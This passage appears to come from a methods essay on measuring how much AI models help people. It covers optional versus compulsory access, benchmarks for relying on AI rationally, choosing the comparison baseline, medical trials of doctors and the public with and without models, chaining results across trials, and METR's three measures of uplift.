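| Never uses it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
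| Chooses correctly three times in four | 45 | 10 | 450 − 200 = 250 |
| Always chooses correctly | 60 | 0 | 600 |

If the person chooses correctly with probability *c* on both kinds of task, they can expect to save 600*c* − 800(1 − *c*) minutes, which is zero when *c* is about 57%. Anyone less accurate than that is better off without access to the model. Always choosing correctly would save ten hours, but deciding would use up all of that time if it took six minutes a task.

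The person's choices should be judged by the time they save or lose, as well as by how many are correct, because some mistakes waste more time than others. Using the model wrongly loses 20 minutes, while failing to use it when it would help misses a saving of only 10. Someone who always uses the model therefore loses 200 minutes overall, and someone who never uses it loses none, even though the first person chooses correctly on 60 tasks and the second on only 40. The person should use the model only when the chance that it will help is above two in three.

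People sometimes use a chatbot when they would be faster without it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. When the researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without a chatbot, the easy tasks took 70 seconds with it and 60 without. Yet people who were free to choose used the chatbot on 38% of the easy tasks. If it slowed those tasks by the same 10 seconds, having the option added an average of about 4 seconds per easy task.

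One likely reason is that people expected too much of the chatbot. Across easy and harder tasks, they predicted that it would save 56 seconds a task, but it saved about 8 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. They accurately predicted how long they would take without it but underestimated how long they would take with it. Just writing the request took 49 seconds on average.

They may have wanted to save effort as well as time, since people assigned to use the chatbot reported less mental effort than those working without it. But using it also seems to have been habit-forming. People who had been required to use the chatbot for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started without it.

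Other people ignore a model that could have helped them. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training or experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam. After answering each question, they read an analysis by one of eight models and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

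Participants gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in about 3% of cases. They ignored good advice much more often. When they started with a wrong answer and the model had the right one, they switched to the right answer only 36% of the time. The models were right 65% of the time overall, so participants would have scored higher by adopting the model's answer every time. But the models' accuracy ranged from 50% to 93%, so always agreeing would have worked much better with some than with others.

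### Trials of access and trials of compulsory use

A trial of access lets one group use the model when they want to, while a trial of compulsory use requires that group to use it on every task. The measured effect can be positive in one trial and negative in the other, even with the same people and the same model.

Suppose the 100 tasks in the invented example take 30 minutes each without the model, and people with access to it correctly decide whether to use it three times in four. They average 27.5 minutes a task, so a trial of access would show a saving of 2.5 minutes. People who have to use the model average 32 minutes, so a trial of compulsory use would show a loss of 2 minutes. An employer needs the first result to decide whether to buy subscriptions, and the second to decide whether to require staff to use AI.

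Researchers might also report the average saving on tasks where people chose the model. The person in the example used it on 55 tasks and saved 250 minutes, or about 4.5 minutes per use. Using it on the other 45 tasks too would lose 450 minutes, because it would help on only 15 of them and hurt on 30. A manager who saw the average saving might want the model used on those tasks anyway.

In the medical experiment, access to the models and compulsory use would both have produced a gain, but the gain from compulsory use would have been larger because participants trusted the models too little. The 19% slowdown that METR measured was the effect of giving programmers access to AI, so they could have avoided at least some of it by using AI less.

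*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to report the effect of being assigned access separately from the effect on those who used it. The main analysis should compare the groups as assigned, whether or not people used the model. The guidelines also ask researchers to define compliance with the assignment, for example as using the AI tool on more than 80% of tasks. That threshold suits a trial of compulsory use, but in a trial of access it would count the best chooser in the invented example as noncompliant, because that person uses the model only on the 60% of tasks where it helps.

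### The benchmark of a rational decision-maker

The proof about access resembles a classic result about information. Extra information can't harm someone who uses it perfectly, because they can always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* builds on this result by splitting the effect of AI advice into two parts:

realised benefit = marginal value of the AI's information − cost of misusing it

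The marginal value is what a perfect user would gain beyond what they already know, so it is never negative. The realised benefit is negative whenever the loss from misuse exceeds the marginal value.

People can misuse advice by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a valuer measures how far a house's price is from the local average, and the measurement errors vary as much as the prices do. If the valuer's reading is £12,000 above average, the best estimate is only £6,000 above, because on average half of the gap is error. An AI system then produces the same reading from the same survey. The estimate should stay at £6,000, because the second reading adds no information. A valuer who mistakes it for an independent opinion would raise the estimate to £8,000. Over many houses, this mistake increases the valuer's average squared error by 11%, even though the AI system is as accurate as the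 valuer.

In the paper's model, how much such a person gains from AI depends on how much evidence the person and the AI share. If they share little, even a weak system helps. If they share a moderate amount, a weak system does harm and only a stronger one helps. If they share most of their evidence, the person should either decide alone or, once the system is good enough, leave the decision to it.

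Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how far people fall short of using AI advice perfectly. They imagine a rational decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI are to be right, given everything visible about a case. Their *rational baseline* is the result of always following the person's own judgment or always following the AI, whichever does better on average. Their *rational benchmark* is the best average result anyone could get by choosing between the two case by case with the available information.

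In the invented example, never using the model saves 0 minutes and always using it loses 200, so the rational baseline is 0. If the person could tell from each task whether the model would help, the benchmark is 600 minutes. If they couldn't tell, a rational person would never use the model, and the benchmark would also be 0. We therefore shouldn't blame a person for missing a gain that nobody could have foreseen.

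If the clues are there, the person who chooses correctly three times in four saves 250 minutes, 350 fewer than the benchmark. Guo and colleagues' method divides this shortfall into two losses. The person used the model on 55 tasks. A rational person limited to 55 uses would have picked only tasks where it helps and saved 550 minutes. So 300 minutes of the shortfall come from using the model on the wrong tasks, and the other 50 come from using it too few times.

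| Source of the loss | Calculation | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model too little or too much | 600 − 550 = 50 minutes | 8% |
| Using the model on the wrong tasks | 550 − 250 = 300 minutes | 50% |

Advice to use AI more often or less often could recover at most 50 minutes. To recover the rest, the person has to get better at telling which tasks suit the model.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. People with the advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but only by a small part of what was possible. The original researchers had suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that this reduced performance only slightly, and that accepting the advice on the wrong questions reduced it far more. In another experiment,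 on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by also consulting people.

These benchmarks are hard to estimate. When every question is different, a benchmark fitted to the results can look unrealistically good because the fitting already used the answers. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions by grouping similar questions, and the conclusions held.

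People can leave much of an AI system's information unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a study in which thousands of people judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments still contained only about 30%.

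Extra information can also make people's decisions worse. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, examined experiments that added explanations to an AI system's predictions. In one, people judged whether beer reviews were positive, and showing them reasons for both possible answers lowered their accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In another, which used hotel reviews, accuracy rose by about 7 points when the explanation highlighted words at random. A rational decision-maker would have gained nothing from the random highlights, so people must have improved by changing how they used the information they already had.

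*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) emphasises that all of this requires a right answer to score decisions against. A study of business plans may not have one, unlike a study of exam questions. These experiments also usually give the person only their own judgment as an alternative to the AI. A doctor at work could also ask a colleague or order another test, so the experiments may overstate what the doctor would lose without the AI.

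### Naming what the model displaces

To measure a model's benefit over the next-best option, researchers have to decide which alternatives to allow. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies or were running one in mid-2025. Some restricted their control groups to basic internet search or software without AI, while others provided human experts or alternative software.

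One interviewee, a university researcher, gave the example of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. Programmers already had editors that completed words and commands, so an effect of Copilot is "always relative to something". If researchers gave the control group a plain text editor, they would credit Copilot with help that programmers were already getting from older software. Paskov and colleagues observe that language models rarely replace a single tool; people add them to the tools they already use, which makes the alternative harder to define.

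The interviewees proposed that researchers describe the technology or workflow that the model replaces. For the tenant, this might be searching for ten minutes, checking the official guidance and calling a friend. Readers who would have done something else can then see that the result may not apply to them. Interviewees also suggested standard control conditions for common settings, such as academic research, to make studies of similar work easier to compare.

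The template sentence in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes it harder to leave the alternative out. It has blanks for the people and tasks, the type of AI access, the size of the effect and the outcome, followed by "compared with [counterfactual]" and the study period. For an invented trial at an insurance company, the completed sentence might read:

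"Over eight weeks, optional access to the model reduced the time staff spent on each routine letter by 2.5 minutes (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5), compared with the company's templates and web search."

The guidelines treat a claim that doesn't fit the template as a likely sign that the researchers have concluded too much.

Researchers can fill the last blank only with their control condition, which may not be what anyone would have used without the model. If the staff would normally have asked a colleague but the trial forbade it, the sentence would be accurate but would overstate what they would lose without the model. Another of the guidelines recommends giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off. This prevents researchers from mistaking the benefit of a better-designed screen for the benefit of AI, but hardly anyone's next-best option is the same interface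 without the AI.

### Different people, different alternatives

One objection to this baseline is that the next-best option varies between people and over time. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted to study legal work but recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Without the model, a student might use a textbook, while a lawyer might use a paid database or ask a partner in the firm. An accurate estimate of the students' benefit could therefore be wrong for lawyers.

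Next-best options are also hard to observe, and asking people about them may not work. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, one group predicted that they would use AI on 20% of the easy tasks, while a similar group actually used it on 38%. People who misjudge how often they would use a chatbot may also misjudge what they would do without one.

A third difficulty is that alternatives improve over time. Suppose a user has an original model, and each of the next five models is worth 10 more to them than the one before it. If five studies each use the previous model as the next-best option, each will report a gain of 10, although the last model is worth 50 more than the original. An interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, because a series of small changes in the reference point can hide a large change in what people can do.

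Researchers can address much of this by reporting the benefit against several baselines and weighting each by how often it applies. The table below shows this calculation for two invented towns, using the values from the tenant's original question. The clinic is little known in the first town and well known in the second.

| What the tenant would otherwise do | Benefit of using the model | Tenants per 100, first town | Tenants per 100, second town |
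|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | +50 | 15 | 10 |
| Search the web | +15 | 50 | 20 |
| Ask a rival free model | −5 | 30 | 10 |
| Go to the legal clinic | −60 | 5 | 60 |
| **Weighted average** | | **+10.5** | **−28.5** |

If every tenant used the model, the average tenant would gain 10.5 in the first town and lose 28.5 in the second. If tenants used the model only when they had no better alternative, the average gains would be 15 and 8. Someone in a third town can apply local shares to the same four benefits. Researchers can also use a single row, such as web search, to compare studies from different years, which reduces the boiling-frog problem.

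The weighted average can be wrong if the people who would choose an option get more from it than others do. Suppose the tenants in the first town who would search the web are good at it, so searching is worth 65 to them, compared with 55 to the average tenant. Their benefit from the model is then 5 instead of 15, and the town's average falls from 10.5 to 5.5. A trial that randomly assigned tenants to search would not reveal this, because it would include people who would not have chosen to search.

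Researchers can avoid the problem by letting the control group do whatever they would normally do, apart from using the model. Each person then picks their own next-best option, so the group's average weights each option by how many people chose it. The result is realistic for that place and time, but it is a single figure that nobody can adjust for a town with different alternatives. The control condition also varies from person to person, a drawback that Freedland and colleagues describe for routine care in medical trials. Recording what each person did would at least let readers judge whether the mix of options resembles the one in their own setting.

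Weighting by frequency is also wrong for some decisions. The guidelines warn that an average can hide harm to a subgroup, and it can also hide a dangerous benefit. If 99 people in 100 could already find the instructions for making a weapon, or would never use them, a model that supplies those instructions has almost no average effect. A government deciding whether to restrict the model would care mainly about the one person who couldn't otherwise find the instructions and might use them.

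## Experiments with several comparison groups

Researchers can measure a model's benefit against several baselines most cleanly in one experiment, where everyone gets the same tasks and graders, so that little changes except the comparison. Most experiments of this kind come from medicine. They usually score people working without a model, people working with one, and the model alone on the same cases.

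### Medical questions from the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they had fallen ill at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, covering conditions from a cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors listed the conditions that counted as relevant.

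The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. They told the control group to use whatever they would normally use at home, so its members picked their own next-best option. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of roughly 47%. About 43% of all participants chose the right level of care, with no significant difference between groups. Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%.

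People were worse at naming the condition with these models than with what they would have used anyway, and no better at deciding what to do. But someone who compared the models' own answers with the control group's would have concluded that the models were much better than an ordinary person with a browser.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they were given the whole scenario. People often left out important symptoms: in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message was incomplete. People's final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, while 39% of the conditions in people's final answers were right. People were therefore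 hardly better at choosing among the suggestions than chance.

The 95% figure makes the models look better than they were. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so an answer that named more conditions had more chances to match. Participants named only 1.3 on average. The question about care allowed only one answer, and the models led by about 13 points on it. Bean and colleagues also added the tests of the models alone after registering their plan for the experiment. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better by themselves. It is harder to predict whether people would do better with newer models, because much of the loss came from what people typed and what they did with the reply.

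### Doctors with and without a model

In an influential earlier experiment, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), researchers randomly assigned 50 US doctors in late 2023 to work with or without GPT-4 for an hour on up to six cases based on real patients. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate, but the researchers told the control group not to use language models. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, their final diagnosis and their next steps.

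Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and an estimated lead of 16 points over the doctors without it. A hospital that compared GPT-4 alone with unaided doctors would have been impressed, but comparing doctors with and without GPT-4 would have given it little reason to pay for the model.

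Neither finding is as firm as later accounts sometimes suggest. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the confidence interval for the effect of access rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The review adds that nobody tested the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing correct suggestions. GPT-4's score comes from three runs of six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. The confidence interval for its 16-point lead is 2 to 30 points.

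A companion trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors five cases about treatment and testing decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

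#### A tool built for doctors

Several of the same researchers then tried to fix the problem by changing the tool. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4 to assess each case, compare its assessment with the doctor's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. In a trial with 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's assessment before giving their own and scored 85%. The other 43 gave their own first, could then revise it, and scored 82%. Doctors using conventional resources scored 75%. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on which of the paper's summaries one uses, and its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant.

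The trial had no separate group without AI. Everett and colleagues took the 75% from the doctors who answered first, using their answers from before they saw the AI's. For those doctors, the rise from 75% to 82% is a before-and-after comparison, so it includes any gain from looking at the case again. They also knew that help was coming and may have tried less hard the first time.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists working in France, on kidney cases. They scored a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. The control group got 37.2% of cases right. Doctors in the AI group got 25.4% right before they saw GPT-5's suggestions and 57.5% afterwards. GPT-5's benefit is therefore 32 percentage points when compared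 with the same doctors' first answers, but only 20 when compared with the control group. The randomised comparison is safer because the control group's answers could not have been affected by expecting a suggestion.

GPT-5 alone got 77.1% right. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctor switched to a correct answer in 85 of these. Doctors almost never gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion.

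#### Training, and a case in which people beat the model

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. The doctors completed 20 hours of training in using AI, according to LUMS, the lead researchers' university. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4o. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

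Both groups had the AI training, so the trial can't show how much of the 29-point gap depended on it, though the researchers conclude that doctors need such training. The doctors without GPT-4o also scored far lower than the US doctors in the earlier trial, which left more room for any kind of help to raise scores.

In one recent trial, people did better than the model they were using. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 German students three cases of joint and immune disease. Students without a model named the correct diagnosis in 32.4% of cases, and students with GPT-4o did so in 77.5%. GPT-4o's top suggestion was right in 71.6%.

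The students gave 6 more correct answers than GPT-4o, out of 102. They were right 14 of the 29 times its suggestion was wrong, and wrong 8 of the 73 times it was right. A split of 14 to 8 could easily be due to chance. The results also varied greatly between cases. On one, nobody in the control group found the diagnosis, while 85% of the students with GPT-4o did. On another, GPT-4o usually suggested a childhood form of arthritis for a 20-year-old woman. The share of students with the right answer fell from 73.5% before they saw its suggestion to 52.9% afterwards, slightly lower than in the control group.

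The table gives the scores from these experiments and the verdict against each alternative.

| People and model | Without the model | With the model | Model alone | With the model, compared with going without | With the model, compared with the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,298 UK adults naming a condition, three 2024 models | about 47% | under 34.5% | 94.9% | Worse | Worse |
| The same adults choosing a level of care | about 43% | about 43% | 56.3% | No clear difference | Worse with two models, unclear with one |
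| 50 US doctors, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | No clear difference | Worse |
| 70 US doctors, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% to 90% | Better | No clear difference |
| 58 doctors in Pakistan, GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | Better | Worse |
| 97 doctors, mostly in France, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | Better | Worse |
| 68 German medical students, GPT-4o | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% | Better | No clear difference |

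The 2024 finding that access to a model barely helps doctors has mostly not held up. *AI Consilium* cites pooled analyses from 2026 in which doctors with models outperformed doctors without them on several measures of diagnosis, though the results varied widely and the studies had a substantial risk of bias. In *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands also did better with GPT-4o than without it. Better models only partly explain the change, because the later trials also tended to have weaker baselines: students, doctors who scored 43% on their own, and kidney specialists whom the researchers gave no other resources.

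The gap between assisted people and the model alone has been more persistent. It remained large for the doctors in Pakistan and France, and nearly closed only with the customised tool and in the students' trial.

Some studies that compare three conditions are too small to be conclusive. Olsson (2026) describes an experiment in which two medical students appraised 12 published trials with and without GPT-4o, with a month between the two attempts, and GPT-4o appraised the same trials alone. In this crossover design, each student serves as their own control, but two students can't represent medical students in general. The accuracy of the written answers differed significantly across the three conditions overall (P = .04), but no pairwise difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Completeness and overall quality did not differ significantly. With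 samples this small, the lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the three conditions are equally good.

### Using a model and leaving the work to it

A doctor wondering whether to consult a model and a hospital wondering whether to let it diagnose patients by itself need different subtractions:

gain from using the model = person with the model − person without it

gain from handing over the task = model alone − person with the model

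In the kidney cases, using GPT-5 added about 20 points, and handing over the task would have added about another 20. For the German students, using GPT-4o added 45 points, but handing over the task would have lost 6. A gain from using a model therefore doesn't show whether handing over the task would do better.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.64, which is medium to large. But they did worse, by an effect size of 0.23, than whichever performed better alone in each experiment, the person or the AI.

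When people outperformed the AI, adding it tended to help, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. This is probably because someone who knows the task better than the AI can recognise its mistakes, while someone who knows it less well will overrule some of its correct answers. The combination also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on those that involved creating something, such as text or images. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so their results apply more to older prediction systems than to current language models.

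Comparing the combination with the better of the two also slightly understates the combination's benefit, because the higher of two measured scores is partly luck. If a person and a model both have a true average of 70, and each measured score is typically off by 3 points, the higher of the two will average nearly 72. A combination that truly scores 71 would then appear worse.

#### What "the model alone" includes

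People did part of the work in all of these experiments. In the medical ones, doctors had already examined or imagined a patient, chosen the facts that mattered and written them down in order. Goh and colleagues warn that their cases don't test skills such as interviewing patients and collecting information. A person at home with chest pain has no written case and must decide what to mention, and in Bean and colleagues' experiment much of the models' advantage disappeared at that step.

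Bean and colleagues tried to imitate this step by having GPT-4o play the patient. It read the scenario, asked another model for advice and answered the questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the real participants but far below the 94.9% that the models achieved when given the full text. Even a patient that read the scenario carefully and typed fluently lost information in conversation. Simulated patients are no substitute for testing with people, because their scores on individual scenarios barely correlated with those of real participants.

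A person can also change what the model concludes. A doctor who shares their own diagnoses before asking for a second opinion may partly get the same diagnoses back. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI was instructed to form its own view before considering the doctor's. Yet when it had already seen the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases checked, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them.

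The model's score when working alone therefore mainly indicates how much knowledge is going unused, and is poor evidence of what would happen if a clinic removed the doctor. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models in which the models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and won less often when the tasks were more realistic and the people more experienced. To find out whether patients could rely on a model without a doctor, researchers would need to let it question real patients, decide which tests to order and deal with incomplete answers, and then compare the results with ordinary care.

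### AI compared with a colleague

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of second comparison, a human teammate. They ran a one-day product development workshop at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in 2024 and analysed the work of 791 employees. They randomly assigned each employee to work alone or in a pair, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side, since that is how the company usually starts developing products. Employees worked on real problems from their own business units, and evaluators judged the quality of the proposals.

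| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 154 people | 155 people |
| Working in a pair | 115 pairs | 126 pairs |

Call the gain from having a colleague *P*, the gain from having AI *A* and the gain from having both *B*, each measured against working alone without AI. The four groups then answer four questions:

- *A* is what AI adds for someone who would otherwise work alone.
- *A* − *P* is how AI compares with a colleague.
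- *B* − *P* is what AI adds to a pair.
- *B* − *A* is what a colleague adds for someone who already has AI.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI significantly improved the work of people on their own, and that a person with AI produced proposals about as good as those of a pair without it. So *A* was clearly positive and *A* − *P* close to zero. The tool helped employees who would otherwise have worked alone, but those who could have had a colleague for the day would have done about as well without it. This comes close to testing Mollick's best available human standard, and Mollick is one of the paper's authors.

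The individual matched the pair's quality using one person's working day instead of two, so *A* − *P* is positive for the company once it counts salaries. But the pairs were formed at random and worked over video calls, so a partner whom the employee knew well and had chosen might have been harder to match. People in the AI groups also got an hour's training and a set of recommended prompts, so *A* includes the training as well as the tool.

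AI raised the average quality of the proposals, and people who used it produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. Balanced proposals are one of the things a company wants from having researchers and commercial staff work together. The benefit came mainly from better ideas, not better choices among them, so human judgment may still have contributed to the results. But no group consisted of the AI alone, so the experiment can't show whether the company would have lost anything by leaving the proposals to GPT-4.

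### Combining results from different trials

Often no single experiment includes both of the options someone wants to compare. If one trial has compared A with B and another has compared B with C, it is tempting to add the results:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

Everett and colleagues reason this way about their customised version of GPT-4. They never compared it with ordinary GPT-4 in the same trial. Instead they point to the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors with ordinary GPT-4 did little better than doctors with conventional resources. Using the larger result for the customised tool, the calculation is:

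customised − ordinary = (customised − conventional) − (ordinary − conventional) = 9.9 − 2 = 7.9 points

The difference is uncertain because both trials' estimates are, with margins of about ±5.2 points on the 9.9 and ±6 on the 2. For independent trials these margins combine as √(5.2² + 6²), or about 7.9, so the interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 16 points. For doctors who saw the AI's view second, the same calculation gives a gain of 4.8 points and an interval from about −2 to 11. The customised tool clearly beat conventional resources, but the evidence that it beat ordinary GPT-4 is much weaker.

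This chain is better than most because the two trials used the same cases and scoring, and the doctors without AI scored almost the same in both, at 74% and 75%. But the two sets of doctors still might not gain equally from the same tool. About 39% of the doctors in the later trial used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier one. A facilitator also showed the doctors in the later trial how to paste each case into the tool. Everett and colleagues credit the tool's design for the improvement, but practice and that demonstration could account for some of it.

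Chaining goes wrong more obviously when people differ in skill. Doctors in Pakistan with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and US doctors without any model scored 74%. These figures come from different doctors and different graders, so they aren't evidence that GPT-4o makes doctors worse. Subtracting each trial's control group score first avoids that mistake, and gives gains of 27.5 points in Pakistan and 2 in the US. But much of the 25.5-point difference between these gains may reflect how differently the two groups performed without any model, rather than an advantage of GPT-4o and training over plain GPT-4.

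The treatment also has to be the same in both trials, and "a doctor with GPT-4" can describe several different treatments. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors reading radiology cases were 5.0 points more accurate than the control group when they saw the model's standard answer, and 2.5 points more accurate when they saw a list of possible diagnoses. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the paper reports that the format of the advice had a large effect overall.

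#### Two controls called "internet"

The option that links two trials needs the closest check, because trials can use the same name for different things. Several control groups in this field used "the internet". In Active Site's laboratory trial, participants could search with AI summaries blocked but could not post on forums. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, "the internet" meant whatever people used at home. Nearly all of Roemer and colleagues' students used Google, but more than half of the control group also used Amboss, a medical reference service.

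Comparing two models through separate trials against the internet can rank them wrongly if the trials allow different internet tools. Suppose one trial blocks AI summaries, and the internet without them is worth 55 to tenants. Model X is worth 70, or 15 more. A second trial allows the summaries, which raise the internet's worth to 62. Model Y is worth 72, or 10 more. Comparing these differences makes X look better than Y by 5, when Y is better by 2. Both trials could be free of error, and neither result would look suspicious by itself.

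Researchers avoid the problem by testing both models in one experiment with one control group, as Merali did with 13 models. Where that isn't possible, a third trial that compares X with Y directly can test the chain of comparisons. Readers can also check whether the control groups in the first two trials match if researchers publish a list of permitted tools for each, as Active Site did.

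## Tasks the person would not have done, and estimates made without a control group

People in a trial usually work on the same tasks whether or not they have a model, but at work people choose their own tasks, and a model changes what they choose. An engineer who can write code in half the time may write more of it, including code that nobody would have bothered to write before. An assessor who wants to know how much faster the engineer has become has to decide whether to time the work the engineer used to do or the work the engineer does now. The two results can differ a lot even if everyone agrees how long each task takes with and without the model.

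### Three measures of uplift

In May 2026 two economists at METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, published a note that separates these answers. By *old tasks* they mean what a person would do on a typical day if AI were unavailable. By *new tasks* they mean what the person does once it is available, whether or not a given task involves AI. They define three measures:

uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

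uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

uplift in value = worth of what the person produces with AI ÷ worth of what they produced without it

In their example, a software engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests, both before and after AI arrives. Without AI, a document or a pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request and doesn't change the time for a document.

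| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 ÷ 6 = +33% |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 ÷ 8 = +50% |

To calculate the uplift in value, we need a rule for how much the engineer's output is worth. Cunningham and Whitfill suppose that it is √(documents × pull requests), which rewards a balance between the two. The old tasks are then worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new tasks √(4 × 8) = 5.66. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.41, an uplift of 41%.

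The uplift in value falls between the other two, and this doesn't depend on the particular formula. Suppose the engineer gets AI but keeps the old mix of work. The old tasks now take six hours, and the two spare hours allow a third more of everything, which is worth a third more. The engineer will change the mix only if the result is better, so the uplift in value is at least 33%.

An engineer without AI would need 12 hours to complete the new mix of tasks, so in an eight-hour day they could complete two-thirds of it and get two-thirds of its value. They chose a different mix, which must have been worth at least that much, so the new mix is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old one. Economists find the same ranking when they measure inflation, where the answer depends on whether they price last year's shopping or this year's.

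The gap between the measures grows with the speedup. Suppose a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document still takes an hour. The engineer still does best under the square-root formula by splitting the day evenly. That produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and 4 of each with it. The old tasks take 8 hours without AI and 4.8 with it. The new tasks would take 24 hours without AI and 8 with it. The worth of the output rises from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4.

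| Effect of AI on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| Five times as fast | +67% | +124% | +200% |

In the second case, timing the new tasks gives three times the percentage gain that timing the old ones does, and both measurements are correct.

A randomised trial can fall in between, as METR thinks its own trials of programmers do. The programmers listed their tasks before they knew which ones they could use AI for, so they had little reason to list a task worth doing only with AI. But they knew they would have AI for about half of the tasks, so they may have listed some they would otherwise have skipped.

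### What the ranking assumes

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the ranking for a person who divides a fixed amount of time optimally between tasks. They also assume that AI doesn't make any task slower and that doubling everything the person produces doubles its worth.

According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised the economists' assumptions about the utility function, the formula that converts output into worth. The economists acknowledged simplifying, but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

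The ranking depends on the assumption about doubling. If extra work brings diminishing returns, so that the engineer's output is worth only the square root of what the formula gives, then its value in the first example rises by a factor of √1.41 = 1.19. This 19% uplift in value is below the 33% uplift on old tasks, so the ranking no longer holds.

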